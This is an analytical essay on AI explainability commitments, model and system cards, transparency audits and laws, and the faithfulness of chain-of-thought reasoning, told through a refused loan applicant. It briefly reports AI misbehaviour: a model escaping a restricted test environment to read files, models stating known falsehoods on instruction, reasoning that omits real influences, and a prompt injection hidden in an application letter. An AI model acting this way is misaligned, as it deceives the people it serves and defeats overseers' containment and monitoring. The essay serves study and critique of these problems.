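The intelligibility goal is unusually demanding for a company rule. A team building a credit tool would first have to identify the loan officers and the applicants. It would then have to choose how to measure whether each group could interpret the system's responses "reasonably well", decide what result was good enough for release, and run the test. If the system failed, the team and its reviewers would have to agree on a plan for managing the gap until the team could close it. The rule's wording seems to allow Microsoft to release the system in the meantime.

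Microsoft tied its explainability goal to a system's intended use, not the kind of model inside it, so the goal covers a language model intended for loan decisions but not a chatbot that suggests recipes. This handles general-purpose models better than the OECD's 2024 rewording, which attached "where feasible and useful" to every kind of output. The weakness is that Microsoft decides what the intended use is. If it sells a general model and a lender independently chooses to assess applications with it, the goal may never apply.

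The Standard also fits loan officers better than applicants. Both groups are supposed to remain aware of the danger of relying too much on the system, but applicants don't rely on it. The goal doesn't require Microsoft to give an applicant the reasons for her refusal. Teams also choose their own measures of success, and they had no agreed definition of intelligibility to guide them. Microsoft's notes on the research behind the Standard cite a 2017 paper in which Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim found very little consensus on what researchers mean by the term. The recommended software, InterpretML, relies on feature attribution, which is better suited to explaining a credit formula than a letter.

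### What Microsoft's 2026 report shows

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes the company's principles as "durable" across traditional machine learning, generative AI and AI agents. Its most concrete evidence is for the communication goal. Microsoft introduced new templates for describing its applications and platforms, and has published 20 such documents since January 2026. On disclosure, the report describes progress in combining watermarks with metadata that records where content such as images came from. This covers synthetic content but not the other half of the goal, which is telling people that they are dealing with an AI.

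The evidence on intelligibility is thinner. Microsoft says its transparency documents benefit developers, deployers and end users, a list that leaves out a refused loan applicant. The closest evidence about such applicants comes from a separate review process for sensitive uses, including systems that could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities. Microsoft reviewed more than 450 cases between July 2025 and June 2026. Nearly 30 per cent were custom systems for particular customers, and a tenth of those, or about thirteen, were in financial services. The figures show that somebody at Microsoft looked at these systems before release, but not whether a loan applicant could understand the results.

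Microsoft has since rewritten the Standard. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) explains that the new version separates models, platforms and applications, and adds requirements for particular situations so that the company can update them quickly. The post does not say what happened to the intelligibility goal. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, in its web version, also describes a new chapter on AI that Microsoft buys and uses itself. One of its steps is to inform users about an application's intended uses and limitations. If Microsoft bought a tool for screening job applications, this step would cover the recruiters who used it, but informing rejected candidates would require a different rule.

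Microsoft kept its principle, but it is uncertain whether it also kept the duty to test a system on the people it judges, which mattered far more to an applicant than the principle on the website. The published evidence shows a smaller difference between Microsoft and Google than their principles alone, which suggest that Microsoft explains its systems and Google does not. Both companies have documents about their models, but neither has shown that affected people receive reasons.

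### IBM's pledge and OpenAI's Charter

IBM made one of the plainest pledges of the period in May 2018, when its Principles for Trust and Transparency stated that new technology, including AI, must be transparent and explainable. The principles also said that companies should be clear about who trains their systems, what data they use and, above all, what goes into an algorithm's recommendations.

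That last phrase describes something close to a decision-level explanation. It also implies faithfulness, because the explanation must cover what actually went into the recommendation. IBM addressed the pledge to the public, whose trust it wanted to earn, and did not mention any way to challenge a recommendation.

IBM kept the principle after ChatGPT appeared. It also came to list explainability as one of five "pillars" of trustworthy AI, separate from transparency. The separation helps because a company that treats the two as one can publish a document about a model and claim to have met both. In 2019, IBM released AI Explainability 360, a free toolkit of explanation methods. The toolkit gave engineers a way to keep the pledge, mainly for models that score or classify, but its release is not evidence that IBM's customers used it to give anyone reasons.

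OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, two months before Google's principles, and promised nothing about explainability. The Charter is about artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It covers sharing the benefits widely, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperation with other institutions. The closest it comes to openness is a commitment to publish research, though OpenAI expected safety and security concerns to reduce how much it published in future. Because OpenAI had no explainability commitment to keep or remove, neither the four questions nor the four labels apply.

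OpenAI's Charter did not promise explainability, but the company went on to publish long reports about its models and to study the reasoning they write. Google, which had made the promise, did both as well. This similarity suggests that regulators, customers and the needs of researchers had more influence than the promise did. One comparison is weak evidence, especially because Google was already selling AI to businesses in 2018 and OpenAI had no commercial product.

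## Documents about the model in place of explanations

The long reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic publish with their models descend from the model card, a document of one or two pages. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed that every released model come with one, much as an electronic component comes with a datasheet. They presented the paper in January 2019, almost four years before ChatGPT.

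### What a model card was for

Until then, developers mostly compared models by their performance on a whole test set, according to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022). A model can do well on average but work badly for some people. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, discovered this when commercial face recognition software failed to detect her face. She and other researchers later showed that such systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women, a problem the companies' documentation had not warned buyers about.

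The proposed card has nine sections. For the imaginary lender's three-input formula, they might contain the following.

| Section | Possible contents |
|---|---|
| Model details | A weighted sum of three inputs, second version, with an address for questions |
| Intended use | Small consumer loans; unsuitable for mortgages or job applications |
| Factors | Age and sex, because results may differ by group |
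| Metrics | How often the formula refuses people who would repay, and the score it requires |
| Evaluation data | Four thousand past loans, and why the lender chose them |
| Training data | The same details, or at least the mix of groups if the data are confidential |
| Quantitative analyses | Error rates for each group and for combinations of groups |
| Ethical considerations | Who could lose out, and what the lender did about it |
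| Caveats and recommendations | Too few borrowers over 70 to test reliably |

The quantitative analyses are the most important part of the proposal. Suppose the lender tests its formula on past borrowers who all repaid, with equal numbers of older men, older women, younger men and younger women. The formula would have refused 6 per cent of all these borrowers, but the rate is 4 per cent for each of the first three groups and 12 per cent for younger women. A breakdown by sex alone would show 8 per cent for women, and one by age alone would show 8 per cent for younger people. Only a breakdown by both would show that the formula refuses younger women three times as often as any other group.

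Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the need for combined categories with Emma DeGraffenreid's failed 1976 lawsuit accusing General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges noted that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people as factory workers. They missed that the secretaries were all white and the Black factory workers were all men.

The paper also includes two finished cards. One is for a model that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. Its "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. The second is for software that scores online comments for toxicity. An early version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and a later one did much better. The card rules out using the scores to judge specific individuals.

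Mitchell and colleagues had seven kinds of reader in mind, most of them people who build, buy or regulate AI. The last was "impacted individuals", who could use a card to understand a model better or to pursue remedies. A 25-year-old woman refused by the imaginary lender could not learn the reason from its card, but she could use the card to show a regulator that the formula turned down good borrowers like her three times as often as anyone else.

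The card was never meant to explain individual decisions. The paper mentions interpretability methods and explanations suited to particular readers only as optional additions to the nine sections. It also warns that a card's accuracy depends on its writer's honesty, and recommends using cards alongside other tools such as outside audits.

### Sold beside explanations

Google Cloud announced its first model cards in November 2019, alongside its explanation tools. In *Increasing transparency with Google Cloud Explainable AI*, Frey presented both as ways to act on the AI principles Google had published the year before. The main tool, AI Explanations, calculated how much each input had contributed to a model's output, and customers could share the results with the people who used their models. The cards were instead meant to help developers choose a model and decide how to deploy it responsibly.

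The two products also covered different models. AI Explanations worked on models that customers hosted on Google's platform, so a bank could get a feature attribution for a credit model it had trained on a table of loan records. The cards described Face Detection and Object Detection, two image-recognition features that Google built and rented out. A company renting the face detector got a document about it instead of a feature attribution.

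In 2019 this division probably mattered little to loan applicants, because lenders did not use Google's face detector to assess them. It matters more when a lender rents a general-purpose language model, because the lender then gets only the document.

OpenAI had already started writing model cards for its language models, with a short one for GPT-2 in 2019 and another for GPT-3 in 2020. Both were close to the original format, with sections on intended use and known limitations.

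### From model cards to system cards

The format suited these models less and less. *EvalCards* (2025) traces the problem to the original guidance, which predates general-purpose models and centres on traditional testing. The guidance includes a section on ethics but no structure for reporting safety tests or risk assessments. A table of error rates can cover a smile detector, which has one task and few possible errors, but not the range of requests GPT-4 could receive, from writing a poem to helping with a poison.

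System cards were at first closer to an explanation for the public. In February 2022 Meta published a prototype describing how Instagram ranks the posts in a person's feed. Meta said it used the new name because several models work together in such a product, so a card for each model would not show how the whole behaves. In June 2023 it published 22 system cards for Facebook and Instagram, written for ordinary users, which described the signals that affect what people see and the settings that change it. Readers could learn roughly how the ranking worked and adjust their own feeds, but they could not find out why a particular post had appeared.

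OpenAI used the name for a different kind of document, first for its image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022 and then for GPT-4 in March 2023. The GPT-4 card is about sixty pages long. OpenAI had asked more than fifty outside experts to look for dangerous behaviour, and the card describes what they found on subjects such as weapons, disinformation and cybersecurity. It also compares answers from an early version of the model with those from the released version.

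OpenAI told the public far more about what GPT-4 might do wrong than about how it was built. In the technical report that accompanied the card, the company withheld the model's size, architecture, hardware, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. The original model card had a section for nearly all of these facts, although Mitchell and colleagues accepted that a company might keep some of them confidential.

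Documentation began to replace explanation at about this time. In 2019 a Google customer could get a card describing one model and an attribution explaining the output of another. In 2023 a GPT-4 customer got a card but no comparable means of explaining an answer. OpenAI had never promised explanations, so it broke no promise. Commitments changed only when organisations that had promised explanations turned to documentation instead, as Singapore did for generative models in May 2024.

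### One card from 2026, section by section

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, runs to about 210 pages. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Suppose the lender uses Fable to assess letters of application, and an applicant who was refused turns to the card for help.

| Section | Approximate pages | Subject |
|---|---|---|
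| 1. Introduction | 3 | Training data, crowd workers, usage policy, outside testers |
| 2. Responsible Scaling Policy | 31 | Risk of catastrophe from weapons, automated AI research or misalignment |
| 3. Cyber | 14 | Ability to find and exploit software flaws, and the safeguards |
| 4. Safeguards and harmlessness | 18 | Responses to harmful requests, child safety, mental health, bias |
| 5. Agentic safety | 13 | Misuse of agents, and resistance to hidden instructions |
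| 6. Alignment | 49 | Deception, evasion of oversight, honesty |
| 7. Model welfare | 27 | The model's apparent preferences and distress |
| 8. Capabilities | 40 | Test scores in coding, science, office work and other fields |

The introduction describes the training data as a proprietary mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text written by other models. This is too broad for the applicant to know what the model may have learned about people like her. *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article on the previous version, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed despite the card's length.

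The most useful part of the introduction for a rejected loan applicant is probably its reference to Anthropic's usage policy, which sets requirements for high-risk uses. The 2025 version counted loan approvals among them. When such a use reached consumers directly, the business had to have a qualified person review the decision before it was final, and had to disclose that it used AI. After reading the policy, the applicant could ask the lender whether anyone had reviewed her refusal. But the policy is a rule between Anthropic and its customer, and she has no contract with Anthropic to enforce.

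Section 2 contains the judgements that matter most to the public. Anthropic concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It also raises its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, from very low to low, because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. The next section covers cyber attackers and defenders. A loan applicant has the same interest in both sections as anyone else, but neither has any bearing on her loan.

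Section 4 comes closest to the group results of 2019. About three pages cover the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a public test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when it answers questions about short scenarios involving people from different social groups. For example, a question may ask which of two people did something wrong when the scenario gives no clue. A good score is mildly reassuring to a loan applicant, but it doesn't show how often the model refuses creditworthy women under 30, because reading a loan application is a different task.

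The agentic safety section covers instructions that an attacker hides in a web page or document. This matters to a lender because an applicant could hide a line in her letter telling the model to approve her.

Two findings on alignment could help someone who wants to question a refusal. Earlier models were more likely than Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 to hallucinate inputs, meaning to act on information that nobody gave them, so an applicant would be wise to ask which facts the model took from her letter. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also follow a business's standing instructions to state things they know are false more often than recent Claude models do, if they judge the harm to be low. A regulator who read this would have reason to distrust a refusal letter that either of them had written.

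Section 6 also has about four pages on the model's internal workings. They appear in the part on the reliability of the alignment assessment, so this interpretability research is there to help people checking the card. The welfare section covers how the model is treated, and the capabilities section mainly helps customers choose a model. None of the card's headings mentions credit, lending or explanations for people affected by an output.

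### The four questions

Judging by its vocabulary and subjects, the card is written mainly for safety researchers, regulators and technically skilled customers. A non-specialist could follow parts of the four-page summary, but would soon run into terms such as "CB-1" and "prompt injection". OpenAI publishes a shorter, more readable safety overview beside the card for its GPT-6 Astra model. The overview covers risks to the public and to users, so it is of little use to a loan applicant.

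The card addresses Mittelstadt's questions about how people design, test and govern a model. Of the six kinds of explanation in the British list of 2020, it has a lot of information about safety and performance and a little about data and responsibility. It gives no rationale for any decision about a person.

The question of faithfulness does not apply to the card, because it explains no particular output, but its accuracy still matters. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, though outside groups ran some, and it reports several unflattering results, including a partner's discovery that the model had escaped a restricted test environment to read files. Specialist readers also check the company's claims. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the card for the next version, accuses the company in one heading of gaslighting readers about a threat from autonomous AI. Companies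 can also correct a card after publication. OpenAI added a change log to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) within six days of its release, and one of the changes adds that observing no failures does not establish reliability in every setting.

An applicant can use the card only to ask the few questions already mentioned. She could ask whether a person reviewed her case and which facts the model used. She would first have to find out that the lender used Fable 5.1, which she could not learn from any card. She could learn nothing about her own case from the card's 210 pages, because Anthropic wrote them without knowing about her or the lender's loan process.

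The next version is unlikely to differ in this respect. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced it on 9 November, and Mowshowitz goes through its card under much the same headings, including the scaling policy, cyber, safeguards and agents.

### What the audits found

Most model cards are far shorter than Anthropic's and come from developers who share models on Hugging Face, a public platform. The largest audit of them, *What's documented in AI?* (2024) by Weixin Liang and colleagues, covered 32,111 cards. Nearly three quarters filled in the training section, but only about one in six filled in the limitations section, and a similar share filled in the evaluation section. About 2 per cent covered environmental impact. These figures measure whether a developer filled in a section, so a single vague sentence about bias could count as a discussion of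 limitations.

Liang and colleagues also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor cards or none, and weekly downloads of those models then rose moderately. This gives developers who want their models to spread some reason to write good cards. But the downloads come from people choosing a model, so they give developers no reason to write for the people the model will later affect.

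In a smaller study, *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) looked at what cards leave out. They began with 26 sets of guidelines on AI ethics. They chose these by searching five databases, reducing the results to 83 papers, drawing five at random from each database, and adding the European Commission's checklist for trustworthy AI. They then read three documentation frameworks, three earlier studies of model cards and ten actual cards. From these sources they compiled 43 ethical requirements that documentation might meet, and noted which sources contained each one.

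They found that 21 of the 26 guidelines recommended that developers document how a model generates explanations and for whom. The 2019 model card framework does not include this, although two other frameworks do. None of the ten cards mentioned explainability or described a way to contest harmful behaviour or obtain redress, but all ten described the quality of the model's data, training or test results.

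| Source | Requirements covered, out of 43 |
|---|---|
| European Commission checklist | 34 |
| 2019 model card framework | 20 |
| Five cards that earlier studies had praised | 13 |
| Five cards for trending models | 11 |

In the last two rows, a requirement counts as met if any of the five cards met it, so a typical card met fewer. Puhlfürß and colleagues suspect that developers treat cards partly as marketing.

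Ten cards are too few to support a percentage for the whole platform, and one researcher did most of the coding in each round. The sample also includes an image generator and a model that turns text into lists of numbers for search engines. Neither makes decisions about people, so it is not a serious flaw that their cards don't explain such decisions. The finding that a developer could fully complete a 2019 card without mentioning explainability is more reliable, because anyone can check it against the framework's nine sections.

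A different audit, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, covers the large companies. Researchers at Stanford and other universities have run it since 2023. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that other products build on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Seven companies reported on their own practices, and the researchers collected the information for the other six, partly with an AI agent whose findings they checked by hand.

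The average score was about 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest score in any year, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37. The companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use their models after release.

Part of the drop from 58 comes from changes in the test. The researchers rewrote the indicators for 2025 and made several of them harder, and four of the companies were new to the index. But some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs, for example, published its energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74 per cent of those approached in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

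No indicator covers explaining a decision to the person it affects. The closest ones cover whether users can send feedback, whether there is documentation for responsible use, and whether the developer discloses which uses it prohibits. A company could score 100 without making it possible for anyone to explain to applicants why they were refused. The index measures other things well, but its name could lead readers to take a high score as evidence that a company keeps promises like those made in 2018.

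IBM's score of 95 is strong evidence that the company is open about how it trains its models and on what data, as it pledged in 2018, but not that it keeps the rest of that pledge, which covers what goes into an algorithm's recommendations.

### How documentation became law

Governments have since made some of this documentation compulsory. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act has applied to newly released general-purpose models since August 2025, and the 2026 postponement of the high-risk rules did not affect it. It requires developers to write technical documentation, including how they trained and tested the model, and to give it to the authorities on request. They must also give companies that build the model into their own systems enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. Developers of free open-source models are exempt from both duties unless the model poses a systemic risk.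 All developers, including those of open-source models, must publish a summary of the training data.

A lender that builds its own loan-assessment tool on a rented model should therefore get the second set of documents. The loan applicant gets only the summary of training data, which is available to everyone.

The code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 gives developers one way to comply. It includes a form for recording facts about a model, with each entry intended for the Commission's AI Office, national authorities or companies building on the model. No entry is intended for the public or for people affected, though the code encourages companies to consider publishing what they can. Developers of the most powerful models also send the AI Office a report on serious risks, and publish a summary if doing so is needed to help contain those risks.

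California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires more public disclosure. Anyone releasing a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations must publish a report covering the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their tests for catastrophic risk and disclose how far outsiders took part in those tests. The law lets companies meet these requirements in a system card, which had been a voluntary format. Anthropic refers to both the Californian law and the European code in the introduction to its September card.

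SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in property damage, from a single incident involving dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. This definition does not cover a model wrongly refusing people loans, no matter how many applicants it refuses.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, largely follows the Californian law and is due to take effect in January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours.

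Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which assesses 13 organisations, observes that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private over public disclosure, a shift that also worries some advocates of openness. This is truer of Europe's rules than of California's. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a full public account of how a model could help make a weapon would be dangerous, but that reasoning does not apply to error rates for different groups of people.

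### A different reader

Developers can reasonably answer that a general-purpose model has no single decision to explain. When Anthropic published its September card, no lender had given the model a loan application. The lender would later choose the instructions, the policy and the cut-off, and only the lender would know who was refused. European law places the duty to explain on the lender for much the same reason, and Article 86 of the AI Act also applies to the deployer.

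Some dangers also require a public report, whether or not individuals get explanations. If a model can help an amateur make a chemical weapon, governments and outside experts need to know in advance so they can protect the possible victims. Explaining one answer to one person afterwards would not help those victims. The card for a smile detector had no such danger to cover, and few people would want Anthropic to cut its 31 pages on catastrophic risk to make room for a section on consumer credit.

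The objection to these documents is that their intended readers have changed. In 2019, the list of intended readers included "impacted individuals", though it put them last. The laws now name authorities, companies that build on a model, and the public in general. Commercial pressure has a similar effect. Wan and colleagues found that the three most transparent companies in their index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. Business customers can refuse to buy a model whose training data might get them sued. A loan applicant has no such leverage over a developer, because she is not its customer and often does not know its name.

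A 2019 model card for a credit model would have reported how that model treated different groups of applicants when deciding on loans. The card for a general-purpose model cannot do this for every possible use, and the substitute, a general test for stereotypes, is a poor guide to lending. Refused borrowers have lost the information about group treatment, though few would ever have read a model card, and no card would have given them the reasons for a decision.

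The lender could fill the gap by writing a card for its own loan process. It would run the rented model on a few thousand past applications from people who repaid, and publish how many the model would have refused by age, sex and the two combined. The AI Act comes close to requiring such figures. From December 2027, the instructions for a high-risk system must cover its performance for specific groups where appropriate. But those instructions go to the deployer, in this case the lender, so the applicant will see the figures only if the lender shows them to her.

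## The model's own reasoning text as an explanation

A system card cannot explain why the lender refused the applicant, but the lender's language model can write something that looks like an explanation. Many models now work through a problem in text, called a chain of thought, before they reply. For her application, it might read: "An income of €30,000 gives 6 points. One missed payment takes away 3. Two years in the job add 2. The total is 5 and the policy requires 6, so refuse."

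In 2018, a lender using a simple formula could have sent a rejected applicant almost the same sentences that a language model now writes as its reasoning. But the EU's highest court requires companies to explain the procedure they actually applied, so the lender can send the applicant the model's reasoning text only if it has evidence that the steps described there produced the refusal.

### How models came to write out their reasoning

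In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google found that large language models wrote out their own steps when given a few worked examples before each question. With these examples, Google's PaLM model solved about 57 per cent of a set of school maths problems, up from about 18 per cent when it answered directly. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues got a similar effect the same year by adding the words "Let's think step by step".

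Written steps help because a model makes one pass through its layers for each token, which limits how much it can calculate. Once it has written "6 − 3 = 3", it can use that 3 as an input to the next step. A model that answers immediately has to do all the arithmetic in a single pass.

Developers later made this practice part of training. OpenAI's o1 (September 2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning. In the simplest form of this training, the model writes many attempts at a problem, a program checks each final answer, and the weights are adjusted to make text like the successful attempts more likely. The reward depends on the answer, so an accurate account of how the model reached it raises the reward only if writing that account helps the model get the answer right.

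One advantage of never grading a model's reasoning for its appearance is that the reasoning is under less pressure to look helpful and harmless. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that when somebody merely prompts an ordinary chatbot to think aloud, the text is under the same pressure as the chatbot's other output.

Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026) compares a model's reasoning steps to what a tutor might say to a student, and many researchers have treated these steps as an explanation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, examined 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought and estimated that 244 presented them as a way to make a model interpretable. The share was higher among papers on medicine (16 of 42) and autonomous systems (17 of 27). Earlier reviews that Atakishiyev and colleagues summarise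 also list chain of thought as an explanation method, alongside feature attribution.

### Plausible, legible and faithful

Reasoning is legible if a reader can follow it and plausible if the reader finds it convincing. It can be both without being faithful to the process that produced the answer. For example, if the lender's model refused the applicant because of her address, a clear calculation about income and missed payments would hide the real reason.

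Even faithful reasoning can be hard to read. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, has read a great deal of unpublished reasoning from leading models. *人类，越来越难理解AI* (roughly, "Humans find AI harder and harder to understand"; Techno 之王, 2026) reports that Schoen noticed words such as "craft", "illusions" and "marinade" becoming far more common in the reasoning as training went on. Schoen estimates that these words have roughly their English meaning only about a third of the time. Such text may be useful to the model, but a lender could hardly use it to explain a decision to an applicant.

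A loan officer can tell by reading a model's reasoning whether it is legible and plausible, but not whether it is faithful, because an invented reason can be as clear and convincing as a real one.

Barez and colleagues define faithfulness more strictly than most. They require the steps to be sound, to have affected the answer, and to include every relevant cause. A model that refused the applicant because of her address, and wrote that it had, would fail this standard because the reason is a bad one. Yet that explanation would be the most useful one she could get if she were contesting the refusal. It makes more sense to judge separately whether a reason is good and whether it is the real one.

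### The hint test

The most common test of faithfulness plants a cause in the question and checks whether the reasoning mentions it. *CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more faithfully, sets out one version:

1. Ask the model a set of questions and keep those it answers correctly.
2. Ask them again with a hint that suggests a wrong answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
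4. Count how many of those chains of thought acknowledge that the hint affected the answer.

If a model switches to the hinted answer on 40 questions and acknowledges the hint in 10 of them, it scores 25 per cent. Questions on which it did not switch are excluded. The hints suggest wrong answers, since a model that switches from the right answer to the hinted one has probably done so because of the hint. *CRoS* also uses open-ended questions, which make it harder for the model to reach the hinted answer by guessing. A second language model does the reading in step 4, so the score depends partly on that model's judgement.

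*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Miles Turpin and colleagues, reported an early form of the test in 2023. The researchers arranged multiple-choice examples so that the correct answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern on new questions, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. According to Barez and colleagues, the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern. In another experiment, closer to the applicant's situation, models gave answers that followed social stereotypes and justified them on other grounds.

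The same year, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic edited the reasoning itself, cutting it short or inserting mistakes before letting the model finish. A lender could do this by changing "one missed payment" to "no missed payments" halfway through the model's reasoning. If the model still refused the loan, it was probably not relying on that sentence. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), Lanham's team found that models varied widely in how much they relied on their written steps, and that the reasoning seemed less faithful in larger models. Both studies predate models trained to reason.

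In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, gave the hint test to two reasoning models. The hints pointed to wrong answers in multiple-choice questions, and both models usually left the hints out of their reasoning. James Chua and Owain Evans compared one of these models with a predecessor without reasoning training. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) extended the test to 12 models with published weights, using 498 questions, six kinds of hint and 41,832 runs.

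| Test | Model | Reasoning that acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek-V3, not trained to reason | 7% |
| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek-R1 | 59% |
| Chen and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
| Chen and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
| Young, lowest score | Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% |
| Young, highest score | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% |

DeepSeek-R1 scored 59 per cent in one study and 39 in another, so the scores depend on the choice of hints and the scoring method as well as the model. The difference between 7 and 59 per cent is more informative, because the same researchers tested both models. It suggests that training a model to reason can make it disclose what influenced it much more often. Young's results also varied with the type of hint. Models acknowledged "sycophancy" hints, which exploit a tendency to agree with the user, in 53.9 per cent of cases,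 and "consistency" hints in 35.5 per cent.

Hints like these are artificial. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open models in conditions closer to office work. They gave each model clues about a user's outlook, such as political leanings, and asked a question whose answer that outlook might affect. The clue appeared either in the user's message or in material fetched by a software tool. It either stated the preference or required the model to infer it from something like a set of emails.

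They counted only reasoning that recorded a decision to tailor the answer, since a model can mention a preference without disclosing that it acted on it. They also calculated how often an answer followed the clue without any such record:

U = F × (1 − V)

F is the share of answers that followed the clue, and V is the share of those answers whose reasoning recorded the decision to follow it. U is the share of all answers that followed the clue without recording that decision. If half the answers follow the clue and 60 per cent of those record the decision, U is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 per cent.

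All 15 models disclosed less when the clue came through a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They also disclosed less when they had to infer the preference. Telling the models that somebody would monitor their reasoning did not reliably increase disclosure. A second judge gave every model a higher disclosure rate, but the main pattern held.

A lender's software would probably fetch the application and credit file with a tool, while the model would have to infer the applicant's religion or ethnicity. Gema and colleagues studied user preferences, so their figures do not apply directly to discrimination against applicants. But they do suggest that reasoning text is least reliable about unstated influences, which are the ones a refused applicant would find hardest to discover.

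### The argument against treating it as an explanation

Barez and colleagues draw on the earlier experiments for a broader argument, which has five premises:

1. People can rely on an explanation only if its steps are sound, affected the answer, and leave out no relevant cause.
2. Experiments repeatedly find chains of thought that fall short of this.
3. A language model calculates along many routes at once, while text presents one step after another, so text tends to leave causes out.
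4. Better training has removed only part of the problem.
5. People nevertheless treat chains of thought as true accounts, even in medicine and law.

"Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability" (2025) concludes that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for a trustworthy understanding of a model, and that nobody should rely on one without further checks.

The evidence for the second premise goes beyond hints. In one kind of failure, a model writes that the long side of a triangle is 16, then uses the correct value of 13 in the next step without comment. Anyone following the written steps would get a different answer, so the model must have found 13 some other way. Models also did better on certain tasks when researchers gave them meaningless filler, such as rows of dots. Some of the benefit of a long chain of thought may therefore come from extra calculation that the words do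 not describe.

Barez and colleagues illustrate the third premise with the square root of 144. A model may retrieve a memorized answer, calculate the answer and match the problem to similar ones, all at once. If someone deletes "12 × 12 = 144" from its reasoning, the model can still answer 12. They acknowledge that much of the evidence about these parallel routes comes from smaller models.

Another of their examples comes from Anthropic researchers, who found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate with a more exact calculation. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, as taught in school. It gave that description after answering, so the example shows little about reasoning a model writes beforehand. But a lender that asks its model to justify a refusal after the fact could likewise get an account that doesn't match how the model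 reached its decision.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that the hint test counts incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. Any short text must leave out most of what happens in a network. In some of the models they tested, more than half of the chains that the hint test flagged as unfaithful were faithful by other measures. Models also mentioned hints much more often when they were allowed to reason at greater length.

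This objection weakens the inference from "the model left out the hint" to "the written steps had nothing to do with the answer", but it does not help the refused applicant much. If the model's sum and her address both contributed to her refusal, the text is only incomplete, but it omits the one factor she could take to court. Reasoning text therefore still needs checking. The suggestion that the design of language models may never allow faithful reasoning is more speculative, and the wide range of scores in Young's test gives some reason to doubt it.

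Barez and colleagues propose keeping chains of thought for communication and checking them in three ways: altering the written steps to see whether the answer changes, training a second model to recognise reasoning that played no part in the answer, and intervening in the model's activations. A lender that rents a closed model cannot intervene in its activations, and it can alter the written steps only if the developer lets it see and edit them.

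### When a model needs its written steps

Barez and colleagues published their paper on 15 July 2025, the same day Korbak and colleagues released theirs. Yoshua Bengio signed both. The papers are compatible because Korbak and colleagues wanted to check reasoning text for signs that a model intends to misbehave, which does not require a complete explanation of every answer.

They argue that one pass through a model's layers allows only a limited number of steps in sequence. If a problem needs more, the model has to store intermediate results, and in the usual design it stores them in the text it has written. On a hard enough problem, the text must therefore contain information that the answer depends on.

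Later tests broadly support this. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two from 2025 that found reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* describes similar evidence that answers depend more on the written steps when problems need more calculation, and in models trained to reason. On easier questions, models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

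The argument has two limits. First, a model can use information in its text that a human reader misunderstands. Second, many consequential decisions are easy enough for a model to make without written reasoning. A language model can add three numbers without writing anything, so its decision on a loan need not depend on the sum it writes down. A model that goes through a year of bank statements is more likely to rely on its notes, so those notes may be better evidence of what it did.

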